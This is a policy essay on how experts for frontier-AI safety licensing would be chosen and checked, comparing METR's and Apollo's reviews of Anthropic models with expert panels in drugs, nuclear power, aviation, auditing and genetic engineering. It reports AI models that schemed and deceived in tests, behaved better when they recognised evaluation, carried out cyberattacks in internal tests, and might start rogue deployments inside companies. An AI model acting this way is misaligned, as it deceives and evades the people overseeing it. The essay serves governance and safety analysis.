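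A repeatable test can do something similar for a safety standard. Suppose a model fails if it breaks into a specified computer network more than twice in 200 attempts, with the same tools and time limit on each attempt. An effective altruist and a White House official should count the same number of break-ins. They may draw different conclusions about P, but the rule doesn't depend on P. Experts would still have to use judgement to choose the network and the pass mark, but they would do so once, in public, before they knew which company the choice would hurt.

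Such tests are a poor way to prove that a disaster is very rare. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts with no failures. A company can ask a model 30,000 dangerous questions and check that it refuses them, but it cannot run 30,000 month-long research projects. Even if it could, the result would mean little if the model behaved differently in real use. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

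Models also become too capable for their tests to measure. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR did not have enough harder tasks ready to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic had the same trouble assessing the risk that AI will automate research and development. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before.

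Even good tests can give different results for the same model. Anthropic's report describes an unreleased model called Model 2. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that report, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capabilities, or roughly a month of progress, but it improved much more on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers. A standard based on the index would have treated Model 2 as a small step, while one based on the researcher test might have triggered a full review.

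Fixed tests therefore work best for questions about what a model can do today, such as whether it can break into a network or help with a known pathogen. They are least useful for judging the risk that a model will escape human control, which depends on how it would behave in situations that nobody can safely stage. The choice of experts matters most for that risk, which is also where critics trust the safety community least.

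### How METR has judged Anthropic's models

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the best evidence of how members of this community judge a developer's case for safety. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. In its first review, METR (2025) agreed with that assessment but doubted parts of the argument for it. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again accepted that the risk was low but asked for deeper analysis, partly because the model might behave better when it knew it was being tested.

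METR's May 2026 review shows that experts can believe a model is safe without accepting the developer's argument. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR found that the argument relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and too coarse a choice of answers, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If METR had seen only that report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed with Anthropic because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

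An affirmative safety requirement would remove part of that second source of evidence, because a developer that has to prove its case before release cannot point to months of uneventful public use. If a regulator had held the February report to METR's standard, Opus 4.6 might have failed on its first submission even though METR thought it was safe. The result would have been a delay rather than a ban, since Anthropic could have tried again with better evidence, such as the larger survey with more detailed answers that METR had recommended. A statistician with no views about AI risk could have made the same complaints about the survey as METR did.

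In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company cited recent security incidents, after three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The company thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of Anthropic's report for METR in October, and called their review "relatively lightweight" because they had only Anthropic's document to work from. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the result questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

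METR had much better access for its next review, in November, and it disagreed with Anthropic about something more specific. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic did not think so. According to SiliconANGLE, the company was watching for "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", and had become less confident that this had not happened.

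This is close to a real case in which the choice of experts decided the result. METR and Anthropic's staff applied the same threshold to much of the same evidence and leaned different ways. There is no standard way to measure the pace of research, so the threshold, a doubling of that pace, is less precise than it looks. Anthropic could also change the threshold, and had updated it since its previous report. A law should not give that power to the company being judged.

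In all five reviews, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low. Experts determined to find AI unacceptably dangerous would not have accepted this five times in just over a year. METR might still have failed these models under a strict numerical threshold, because "low" and "very low" could describe a risk above 1 in 100,000. The reviews also fit the commercial version of the charge, under which we would expect mild verdicts on Anthropic.

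METR has been less reassuring about the industry as a whole. In early 2026, METR and four developers jointly assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission. According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not have made them very robust. METR did not assess subtler ways AI might undermine human control, so even a milder finding would not have shown that the companies' models were safe in general.

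### Has an evaluator ever advised against a release?

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, either to the public or inside the company, because the model schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed the fault responsible, and it released a later version of the model.

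The episode fits neither version of the charge neatly. Apollo told a developer whose cooperation it needed that a model was not fit to use, which counts against the commercial version. It also limited its objection to particular behaviour it had seen in one version of the model, and Anthropic could respond by changing it. Someone who believed all advanced AI was too dangerous would have had no reason to limit the objection this way. This is only one case, and evaluators may have given similar advice in private.

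METR's reports on new models mostly do not advise on whether to release them. METR made no recommendation either way on Mythos 5, for example. It judged that the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

The way a law treated uncertainty could also have changed whether Mythos 5 passed, even if nobody's opinion of the model changed. METR's finding would have counted in the model's favour under a law that required only the most likely answer, but Mythos 5 would have failed under one that required the developer to prove an upper limit on its abilities, because METR's tests were not enough to prove that.

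### Safety cases and the proposal that asks for most

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to work out what would make a safety case convincing. In 2024 its researchers helped write a template for the simplest kind, an "inability" argument, in which the developer shows that a model is not capable enough to cause a given harm. Using cyberattacks as its example, the template breaks the harm down into the ways it could happen, links each one to tasks the model would have to perform, and uses tests to show that the model cannot perform them. A weak model can easily meet this standard, and outsiders can rerun the tests.

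A model that can carry out the attacks needs a different argument. The institute and Redwood Research have sketched one based on control, in which a team of testers plays the part of a hostile model and tries to get past the company's safeguards. If the testers fail, the developer can argue that the real model would fail too, provided the testers were at least as skilled at evading the safeguards. The institute's researchers have also outlined a case that a model is honest, which depends on unsolved research problems. So the standard is easy for weak models to meet, demanding for current ones and possibly unattainable for future ones. The institute has said that its evaluations are not meant to designate any system as "safe", so these documents don't show how often it would pass a model.

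Wasil and colleagues' 2024 proposal, *Affirmative safety*, would require more than the institute's simplest template. Its authors included David Krueger, who had been an expert researcher on Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. In one test the paper describes, the developer receives two models that give identical answers, but one follows its instructions only when its inputs suggest someone is watching. The developer must identify the deceptive model by examining the models' internal workings.

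Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that the technical methods they had in mind were immature. They knew of no case in which research on the inner workings of models had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety, and no way to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. Almost no mathematical proofs existed that a frontier model was safe. They also suggested evidence that companies could already produce, such as strong information security, emergency plans and inspections of safety culture like those at nuclear plants.

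Their sample threshold for the risk of AI escaping human control is 1 in 100,000. Cotra wrote in September 2026 that it is hard to put a confident limit on that risk even over a few months, because AI might suddenly begin to improve itself much faster. If she is right, a regulator who enforced the threshold and demanded proof that models met it would have to fail every frontier model. Of the documents here, Cotra's is the critics' best evidence that the requirement could work as a ban.

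The choice of experts would still matter. If the regulator replaced its panel with engineers who found the idea of AI escaping control absurd, they could pass the model, but only by relying on their prior belief, since the evidence would still be missing. A critic who objects to safety researchers deciding based on their beliefs should object to this too. Congress could avoid both outcomes by setting a looser threshold for this risk or by accepting weaker evidence, and either choice would be open to public debate.

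The proposal's list of risks also includes discrimination and misinformation, each with a sample threshold of 1 in 10,000, and an unprecedented concentration of power, with one of 1 in 1,000. So a requirement that came out of the safety community can cover more than the dangers that community is known for.

### The European code of practice

The European Union has gone further than the United States in turning such ideas into rules with legal weight. Its AI Act places duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and the companies can show they comply by following a code of practice. The final code, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

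Several people who led the drafting of that chapter would worry the critics. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the working groups, including Yoshua Bengio. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that has received money from Coefficient Giving. Others had different backgrounds, such as Marietje Schaake, who chaired the group on governance and is a former member of the European Parliament known for criticising the power of technology companies. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and the chairs published three drafts for comment before the final version. Campaigners against corporate lobbying complained that the AI companies had privileged access to the drafters.

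The drafters did not set a numerical T. A company that signs the code sets its own acceptable levels of risk and must justify and explain them to the AI Office. The levels must be measurable, and the company must add a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. In terms of the earlier example, the company proposes T, estimates P and chooses the margin, and officials can challenge all three.

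Companies evidently thought they could meet this standard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the AI Act. If members of the safety community wanted to write a standard that no developer could meet, they either passed up a good opportunity here or were stopped by the other participants.

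The second explanation matters because a small panel in Washington might have fewer people to restrain it. The code is better evidence of what such experts write with companies, campaigners and officials than of what they would write alone.

### Would legal power change the verdicts?

Critics can reply that these voluntary reviews don't predict how the same people would behave if they could stop a release. Gyges points out that METR's staff know Anthropic can throw them out if they don't "play nice". An evaluator in that position might accept a rating of "low" to keep its access, and become much harsher once it no longer needed the company's goodwill.

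The conditions of METR's work make this plausible. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. It also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text (METR 2026). A regulator with legal powers could demand more information and publish its findings in its own words.

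But while METR still depended on Anthropic, it published several findings that the company can't have welcomed. It called the February argument inadequate and later suggested that the July models might have crossed a warning line. If fear of losing access had controlled METR's reports, METR would probably have left these findings out. It might still have been softer on the overall level of risk, which matters more to Anthropic than the design of a survey, so these findings are only a partial answer to Gyges.

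Legal power would probably make most experts stricter, whatever their beliefs. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster can expect a public inquiry, but if the official blocks a safe model, most of the people who would have benefited will never know. Critics therefore have good reason to expect caution from a licensing body, but this is a reason to worry about the job itself, since an economist or an aviation engineer would face the same incentives.

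The critics' prediction is therefore uncertain, but panels could be compared before any law is passed. Each time METR or Apollo reviewed a model, both the reviewer and an outside firm such as Booz Allen could state whether they would have approved the release on the developer's evidence alone, with T at 1 in 10,000 and a stated rule for uncertainty. They would not be under the pressure that comes with real legal power, but comparing their verdicts would show whether any disagreement came from P or from the treatment of uncertainty.

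## How do other regulated fields choose and check the experts who set their standards?

Other industries have relied for decades on experts to decide whether a dangerous product is safe enough. Drug companies, reactor builders and aircraft makers must all prove safety in advance, and the people who judge the proof have often trained in the industry, worked in it or taken its money. Small, close-knit pools of experts are therefore common. Most of the recorded failures came from experts who were too lenient, though a few came from experts who were too strict.

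### Theories of how experts bend regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in a 1971 article that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", which people now use for his idea. An anniversary essay in ProMarket praises the article but says Stigler overclaimed by presenting regulation for the industry's benefit as the general rule.

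Stigler's theory is about material self-interest. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak tries to explain how American bank regulators came to favour banks before the 2007 financial crisis when few of them seemed corrupt. He argues that regulators more readily accept the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. He cites experiments in which participants trusted members of their own group more, even when the experimenters had formed the groups at random. He also describes an official who, when a bank executive took him for a consumer regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." The official worked for the bank's supervisory agency, which would normally have had staff working on the bank's premises.

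This kind of influence is hard to prove, because a regulator who agrees with a bank may just find its arguments convincing. Kwak (2016) "completely" concedes this problem in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. Anyone who says that effective altruists have captured a standards office through shared beliefs faces the same difficulty. Capture also normally means capture by the regulated industry, so applying it to an ideological group stretches the term. But Kwak's three mechanisms aren't limited to industry, and a shared fellowship or web forum could work the same way as a shared law school.

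Political scientists have a more neutral term for a close-knit group of experts. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defines an epistemic community as a network of recognised professionals with four things in common:

- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problems they study;
- standards for judging whether a claim is valid;
- a policy project, meant to improve human welfare.

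Governments turn to expert networks when they face a technical problem they don't understand, and a network gains lasting influence if its members take posts in government agencies. These networks are defined partly by their members' shared values and policy aims, so finding such values and aims among AI safety researchers would not show that the researchers are less trustworthy than the experts who advised governments on nuclear arms or the ozone layer.

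A community can also be influential without being united. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American arms control experts of the Cold War were several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals. AI safety researchers seem rather similar, since they disagree about whether to pause AI development and whether to work for AI companies.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, questions the idea that advisers can supply facts and leave policy to politicians. Her book *The Fifth Branch* examined scientific advisers to American regulators. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she summarises a central finding that no fixed line separates science from policy and that advisers help to draw it as they work. An AI evaluator who decides how large a safety margin to use is also drawing that line. In *Watching the Watchers* (2013), Jasanoff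 asks who holds the advisers to account, and people in the following fields have answered that question in different ways.

### Medicines

The best-known affirmative safety requirement is in drug law, where Congress wrote the general rule that a company must show its drug is safe and provide substantial evidence that it works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the rule, often after asking a committee of outside experts to vote on the evidence in public. The requirement hasn't worked as a ban, since the FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024. But AI developers have no equivalent to the clinical trial, which is the accepted way for drug companies to prove their case.

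The main fear about the committees is that members will favour companies that pay them. Many leading specialists in a disease have consulted for companies that make treatments for it. The Los Angeles Times article *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* described a study in which 80% of members' consulting agreements were worth $10,000 or less. The economist John Calfee took the study as a sign that most leading doctors put their reputations before their financial interests.

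Federal law generally bars FDA advisory committee members from meetings that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. The FDA can waive the rule if its need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict, or if the interest is too small to matter. It must publish the waiver and the size of the interest at least 15 days before the meeting. The agency also checks for close relationships that could make a member look partial. A similar check in AI would cover many of the friendships between evaluators and people at AI companies.

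*FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, counted how often these conflict-of-interest rules had an effect. Between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA sent 496 invitations to 17 meetings of its opioid committees. Members stayed away because of conflicts 15 times, about 3% of invitations. The FDA granted one waiver, to a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, and made seven exceptions for members who might appear biased.

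The FDA's conflict-of-interest rules for advisory committee members have changed with the political mood. Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012. The FDA once published a ten-step procedure for deciding whether a conflict disqualified a member, but withdrew it in 2019 and had still not replaced it by March 2026. The public can't tell whether the agency treats members consistently, as GAO complains. The FDA also doesn't publish the exceptions it grants to members who might appear partial, and its officials say federal ethics regulations generally forbid it to.

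Researchers have also tested whether committee members with financial ties vote differently. The largest of these studies, Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) notes that two earlier studies had found no significant link between ties and votes. But Pham-Kanter had far more data and separated members by type of tie.

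| Member's financial tie | Odds of voting for the company, compared with members with no ties | If members with no ties vote yes 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Any tie, but only to the company seeking approval | 1.49 times | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, only for that company | 4.97 times | 88% |
| Ties to both the company and its competitors | 1.16 times, which could easily be chance | No clear difference |

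The last column is an illustration calculated from the odds. The study can't show that the money changed anyone's mind, because a company may choose advisers who already like its drug. But it suggests that a tie to one company matters more than ties to several rivals. If the same is true of AI, a regulator should worry more about an evaluator who works only with Anthropic than about one who also works with OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

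Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand later reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*. They found inconsistent evidence that committee members' financial ties were associated with their votes. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at meetings, whose odds of giving favourable testimony were 3 to 6.1 times as high if they had financial ties. One possible reason for the difference is that the FDA screens members for conflicts but only encourages speakers to disclose theirs.

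Strict rules can also exclude the people who know most. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, point out that industry ties may go along with relevant expertise. AI companies use the same argument to defend hiring their former staff as evaluators. To have more people to choose from, the FDA announced a nationwide drive on 30 September to recruit a wider range of experts and consumer voices (FDA, 2026).

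Adding lay members to the FDA's advisory committees has not fully solved the problem of industry ties. By law the committees include a consumer representative, and since 1991 the FDA has also appointed a patient representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies, and at 11% the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. The study didn't test whether these ties affected any votes. A public member of an AI standards panel could have similar ties, for example through a campaign group that receives grants from Coefficient Giving or from an AI company.

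*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA followed its advisers in most cases from 2010 to 2021, but when the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely to favour approval. It also consulted them less often as the period went on. In the best-known disagreement, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 after almost every adviser had rejected the main evidence for it, and three advisers resigned. The FDA's lean towards approval in these disagreements is some evidence against the view that an official who can block a product will always be too cautious.

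### When politicians replace the advisers

A recent dispute over vaccines resembles the charge against AI safety experts more closely than any argument about drug company money. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should receive each vaccine. CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers* reports that financial conflicts were one of his main reasons. BioWorld quotes another reason from his department, which accused the Biden administration of "a concerted effort to lock in public health ideology" through its appointments, 13 of which it had made in 2024.

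Researchers could check the claim about money. A study described in The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, found that the share of members reporting a conflict of interest had fallen from 42.8% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The USC Schaeffer Center, where the study's lead author works, adds that conflicts had been historically low for some time. The claim about ideology is much harder to check. The department's point that Biden had appointed all the members does little to support it, because presidents can appoint competent scientists who also share their general outlook.

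Kennedy's replacements included people who had criticised vaccines. Medical groups sued over the new committee and the changes to the vaccine schedule, and in March 2026 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction (Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026). The order also suspended Kennedy's appointments to the committee. It may be overturned, because one appeal judge said he couldn't tell what authority it was based on (Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*).

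An FDA panel on peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with Kennedy's followers, shows how appointments can make a panel more permissive. Before the panel met, Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, reported that some of its members promoted the products. In July the panel narrowly voted to let specialised pharmacies make four peptides that the FDA had banned three years earlier over safety concerns. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, notes that nobody had rigorously tested them for their purported uses. Since the votes were close, a few appointments could have decided them. Replacing a panel because of its alleged ideology can therefore bring in members with a different commitment, and this applies to AI as much as to medicines.

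### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulation separates the decision about how much risk is acceptable from the engineering more clearly than most fields do. The five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, adopted safety goals in 1986. Under one of these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. The NRC's staff use more practical benchmarks, including the core-damage limit of once in 10,000 years, and engineers estimate whether a plant meets them.

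Much of the detail in nuclear regulation comes from private engineering codes. Committees of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers write the rules for pressure vessels, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes parts of them legally binding. The committees include volunteers from manufacturers, power companies, insurers and government, so the people who write the code often work for firms that must follow it.

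In 1971 the vice-chairman of the society's committee on heating boilers was also an executive at a company that made boiler safety devices. He helped to arrange an official letter suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen used it to put off customers. The rival, Hydrolevel, sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law. The case fits the commercial version of the charge, because the expert made a safety standard too strict for the sake of profit.

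The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and Congress worried that this would make the government lenient. In 1974 Congress split the two jobs and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1978 the NRC began stationing its own inspectors at plants, and after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, it extended this to every operating site. It has also limited how long an inspector can stay at one plant, so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they watch.

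These inspectors are government employees, and a power company can't send them away the way Anthropic could send away METR's staff. They can still miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had let the plant put off an inspection that would probably have found the damage sooner. The agency's inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

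Estimates of reactor risk were also much less reliable at first than the exact benchmarks suggest. A large government study in 1975 put the chance of a serious accident very low, but three years later a review panel found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, severely damaged the cores of five reactors, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The reactors differed too much in design for this rate to measure the risk of any one plant, but engineers can compare their predictions with it.

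### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for American airliners with advice from industry committees. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which the agency interprets as about once in a billion flight hours. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. By the late 2010s, about 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

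The fear was that these employees would put Boeing's interests first. The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this could happen. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

A House committee's investigation of the aircraft, published in 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

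The FAA's own experts also made a serious mistake, and not only because they lacked data. After the first crash, they estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. Officials tolerated that risk for a few months and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, so a good estimate didn't prevent the second crash.

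Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who acts on its behalf and forbidding Boeing to interfere with them. The law still let company employees do this work because the government couldn't easily replace so many specialists. An expert panel reported in 2024 that some of these employees still feared retaliation. In 2019, the FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft, and it gave part of that job back in September 2025.

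AI companies that assess their own models have more freedom than Boeing had. Anthropic sets its own thresholds and makes the first estimate of whether its models cross them. The 737 MAX is therefore mainly a warning about the present system of self-assessment, and only indirectly about a licensing panel of safety researchers.

### Company audits

Auditors check whether a company's accounts follow rules written by private and public boards. The company pays them, which creates a conflict of interest. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. When an Andersen partner objected to Enron's accounting methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the job. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts.

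Auditors can favour a client without being corrupt. In 2002, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which professional auditors judged several ambiguous sets of accounts. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others imagined working for an outside firm that did business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. Since an imaginary client changed the auditors' judgement, a real one could too, such as Anthropic, which will pay Accenture for its evaluations.

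The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. It also made the lead partner on an audit step down after five years, and required members of the audit team to wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the client. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, took over writing auditing standards and began to inspect auditors' work. Exactly two of its five members must be, or have been, certified accountants, so the profession can advise the board but can't outvote the other three members.

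The inspections still find many problems. The board's inspectors judged that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors often choose risky audits, so these figures don't describe audits in general. A poor audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. METR similarly rejected Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 but agreed with its conclusion.

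The new inspectors also took jobs at the firms they inspected. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired staff from the oversight board and used confidential information to learn which of its audits the board would inspect. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams. A cooling-off rule between auditor and client doesn't stop an auditor from hiring its inspectors.

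### Recombinant DNA

Genetic engineering in the 1970s looks most like AI today, because its experts had to write rules before anyone had seen an accident. Recombinant DNA research joins genes from different organisms, and some biologists feared it could create new germs. In 1974 a group of leading researchers called for a pause in the most worrying experiments. The following February, about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to its likely risk.

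In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research on recombinant DNA, issued binding guidelines for its grantees. An advisory committee made up almost entirely of scientists had drafted them. Biosafety committees at universities applied them, so researchers influenced both the guidelines and how they were applied.

Critics feared that scientists would be too easy on their own work. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents to study them. The board included a nurse and a structural engineer, but no molecular biologists. After months of hearings, it recommended allowing the research with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required. Its verdict was close to the scientists' own, which is evidence that the scientists had not simply served their own interests.

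In 1978 the government enlarged the NIH committee to up to 25 people and reserved places for members who knew about law, public attitudes, health or the environment. Local committees also had to include people with no ties to the institution. By then the scientists had begun to think the first rules were too strict. NIH researchers had tested one feared scenario by putting mouse virus DNA into bacteria, and found that the bacteria almost never infected mice. The NIH relaxed its guidelines several times over the next few years, with public members on the committee.

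A small community of biologists, worried about a catastrophe nobody had seen, wrote a strict standard and loosened it when the evidence was reassuring. This counts against the idea that such experts will always defend their initial fears. But the biologists wanted to do the experiments and would gain if the danger proved small, while some AI safety researchers have the opposite incentive.

The financial incentives changed as companies entered the field. In 1999 the teenager Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial whose lead researcher had a stake in a related company. The NIH then found that researchers running similar trials had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious medical problems. The field's later failures therefore look more like those in aviation and auditing than like cases of excessive caution.

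### Experts committed to caution

None of the five histories contains a clear case of experts who made a standard impossible to meet because they believed in a catastrophe. The closest parallels come from environmental regulation and radiation protection.

Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whom critics sometimes accuse of serving environmental groups. He cites other scholars' view that people who seek work at the agency probably already have strong opinions about protecting the environment. Critics make nearly the same argument about people who choose to work in AI safety. But Kwak also cites two legal scholars who think EPA staff care more about their careers, the quality of their work and professional norms. People may join an agency for a cause and still follow its procedures.

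Radiation rules are a closer parallel. Regulators usually assume that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Data on very small doses are too weak to confirm or rule this out, so the assumption is partly a choice to be cautious. In May 2025 Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider it, and blamed the commission's aversion to remote risks for the small number of new reactors since 1978. High building costs and cheap natural gas also discouraged new plants, so the rules can explain only part of the decline. But a technical assumption like this can make a standard stricter without changing the official threshold, as a wide safety margin could for AI.

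Expert communities sometimes help bring about a ban. One of Haas's examples is the scientists who studied the ozone layer. They warned from 1974 that gases in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying ozone. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and later agreed to phase them out. Measurements over Antarctica supported the scientists, and manufacturers found substitutes. A ban that experts favour can therefore be right, but one has to examine the evidence to know whether it is, because the scientists would have shared the same values if they had been wrong.

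In whaling, another of Haas's examples, the experts were less strict than the politicians. Campaigners and governments insisted on a moratorium on commercial whaling, and the International Whaling Commission voted for one in 1982, although its scientific committee had not agreed to recommend it. The scientists later designed a cautious method for setting catch limits. When the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the committee's chairman resigned in protest.

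### How AI compares

| Field | Record of failures | Tests | Pool of experts | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Very large | Mature | Large, with many industry ties | The FDA and the health secretary |
| Nuclear power | Few disasters, many component failures | Mature, but with uncertain estimates of rare accidents | Fairly small | The president for commissioners; an engineering society for code committees |
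| Aviation | Large | Mature, though weaker for new software | Concentrated at manufacturers | Manufacturers, with FAA approval |
| Company audits | Large | Mature, but dependent on judgement | Large, though four firms dominate | The company's audit committee |
| Recombinant DNA in 1975 | None | Very new | Small | The NIH and universities |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Growing for hacking, none for permanent loss of control | New and quickly outgrown | Small | Mostly the developers |

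AI is starting to resemble the older regulated fields when it comes to hacking, because security engineers can study real break-ins and check whether a test predicted them. When it comes to loss of control, AI is closer to recombinant DNA research in 1975. But AI testers have no test as direct as the mouse experiments that biologists could use within a few years to check their fears.

Other regulated fields have also relied on small groups of experts. Boeing's engineers knew one another, and the early rules for genetic engineering came from people who shared laboratories and friends. AI differs in having fewer outsiders who could take over the work. The FDA could call on 1,379 voting members over 15 years, and a hospital specialist can judge a drug trial without working for a drug company. Few people outside the AI companies and the safety groups have examined a frontier model from the inside,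 so a regulator that excluded everyone with ties to either would have trouble filling a panel.

Compared with these fields, AI is weakest in how it appoints its experts. Developers mostly choose their own evaluators, and the White House can quickly remove the head of the government's testing office. Companies also choose their financial auditors, but a public board inspects the auditors' work. No official body is responsible for checking whether AI evaluators are too strict or too lenient.

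## Which rules on membership, funding and appeal would meet the charge?

American law already has general rules on who may advise the government and how private groups write technical standards. Several AI bills would add more, and the evaluators have written a code for themselves. Nearly all these rules deal with jobs, shares and fees, so they address the commercial version of the charge more than the ideological one. Because a regulator can't order evaluators to change their beliefs about AI's dangers the way it can order them to sell shares, a law that guards against shared beliefs has to bring in people who disagree, leave the experts less to decide, or let someone else review their decisions.

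### Balanced committees

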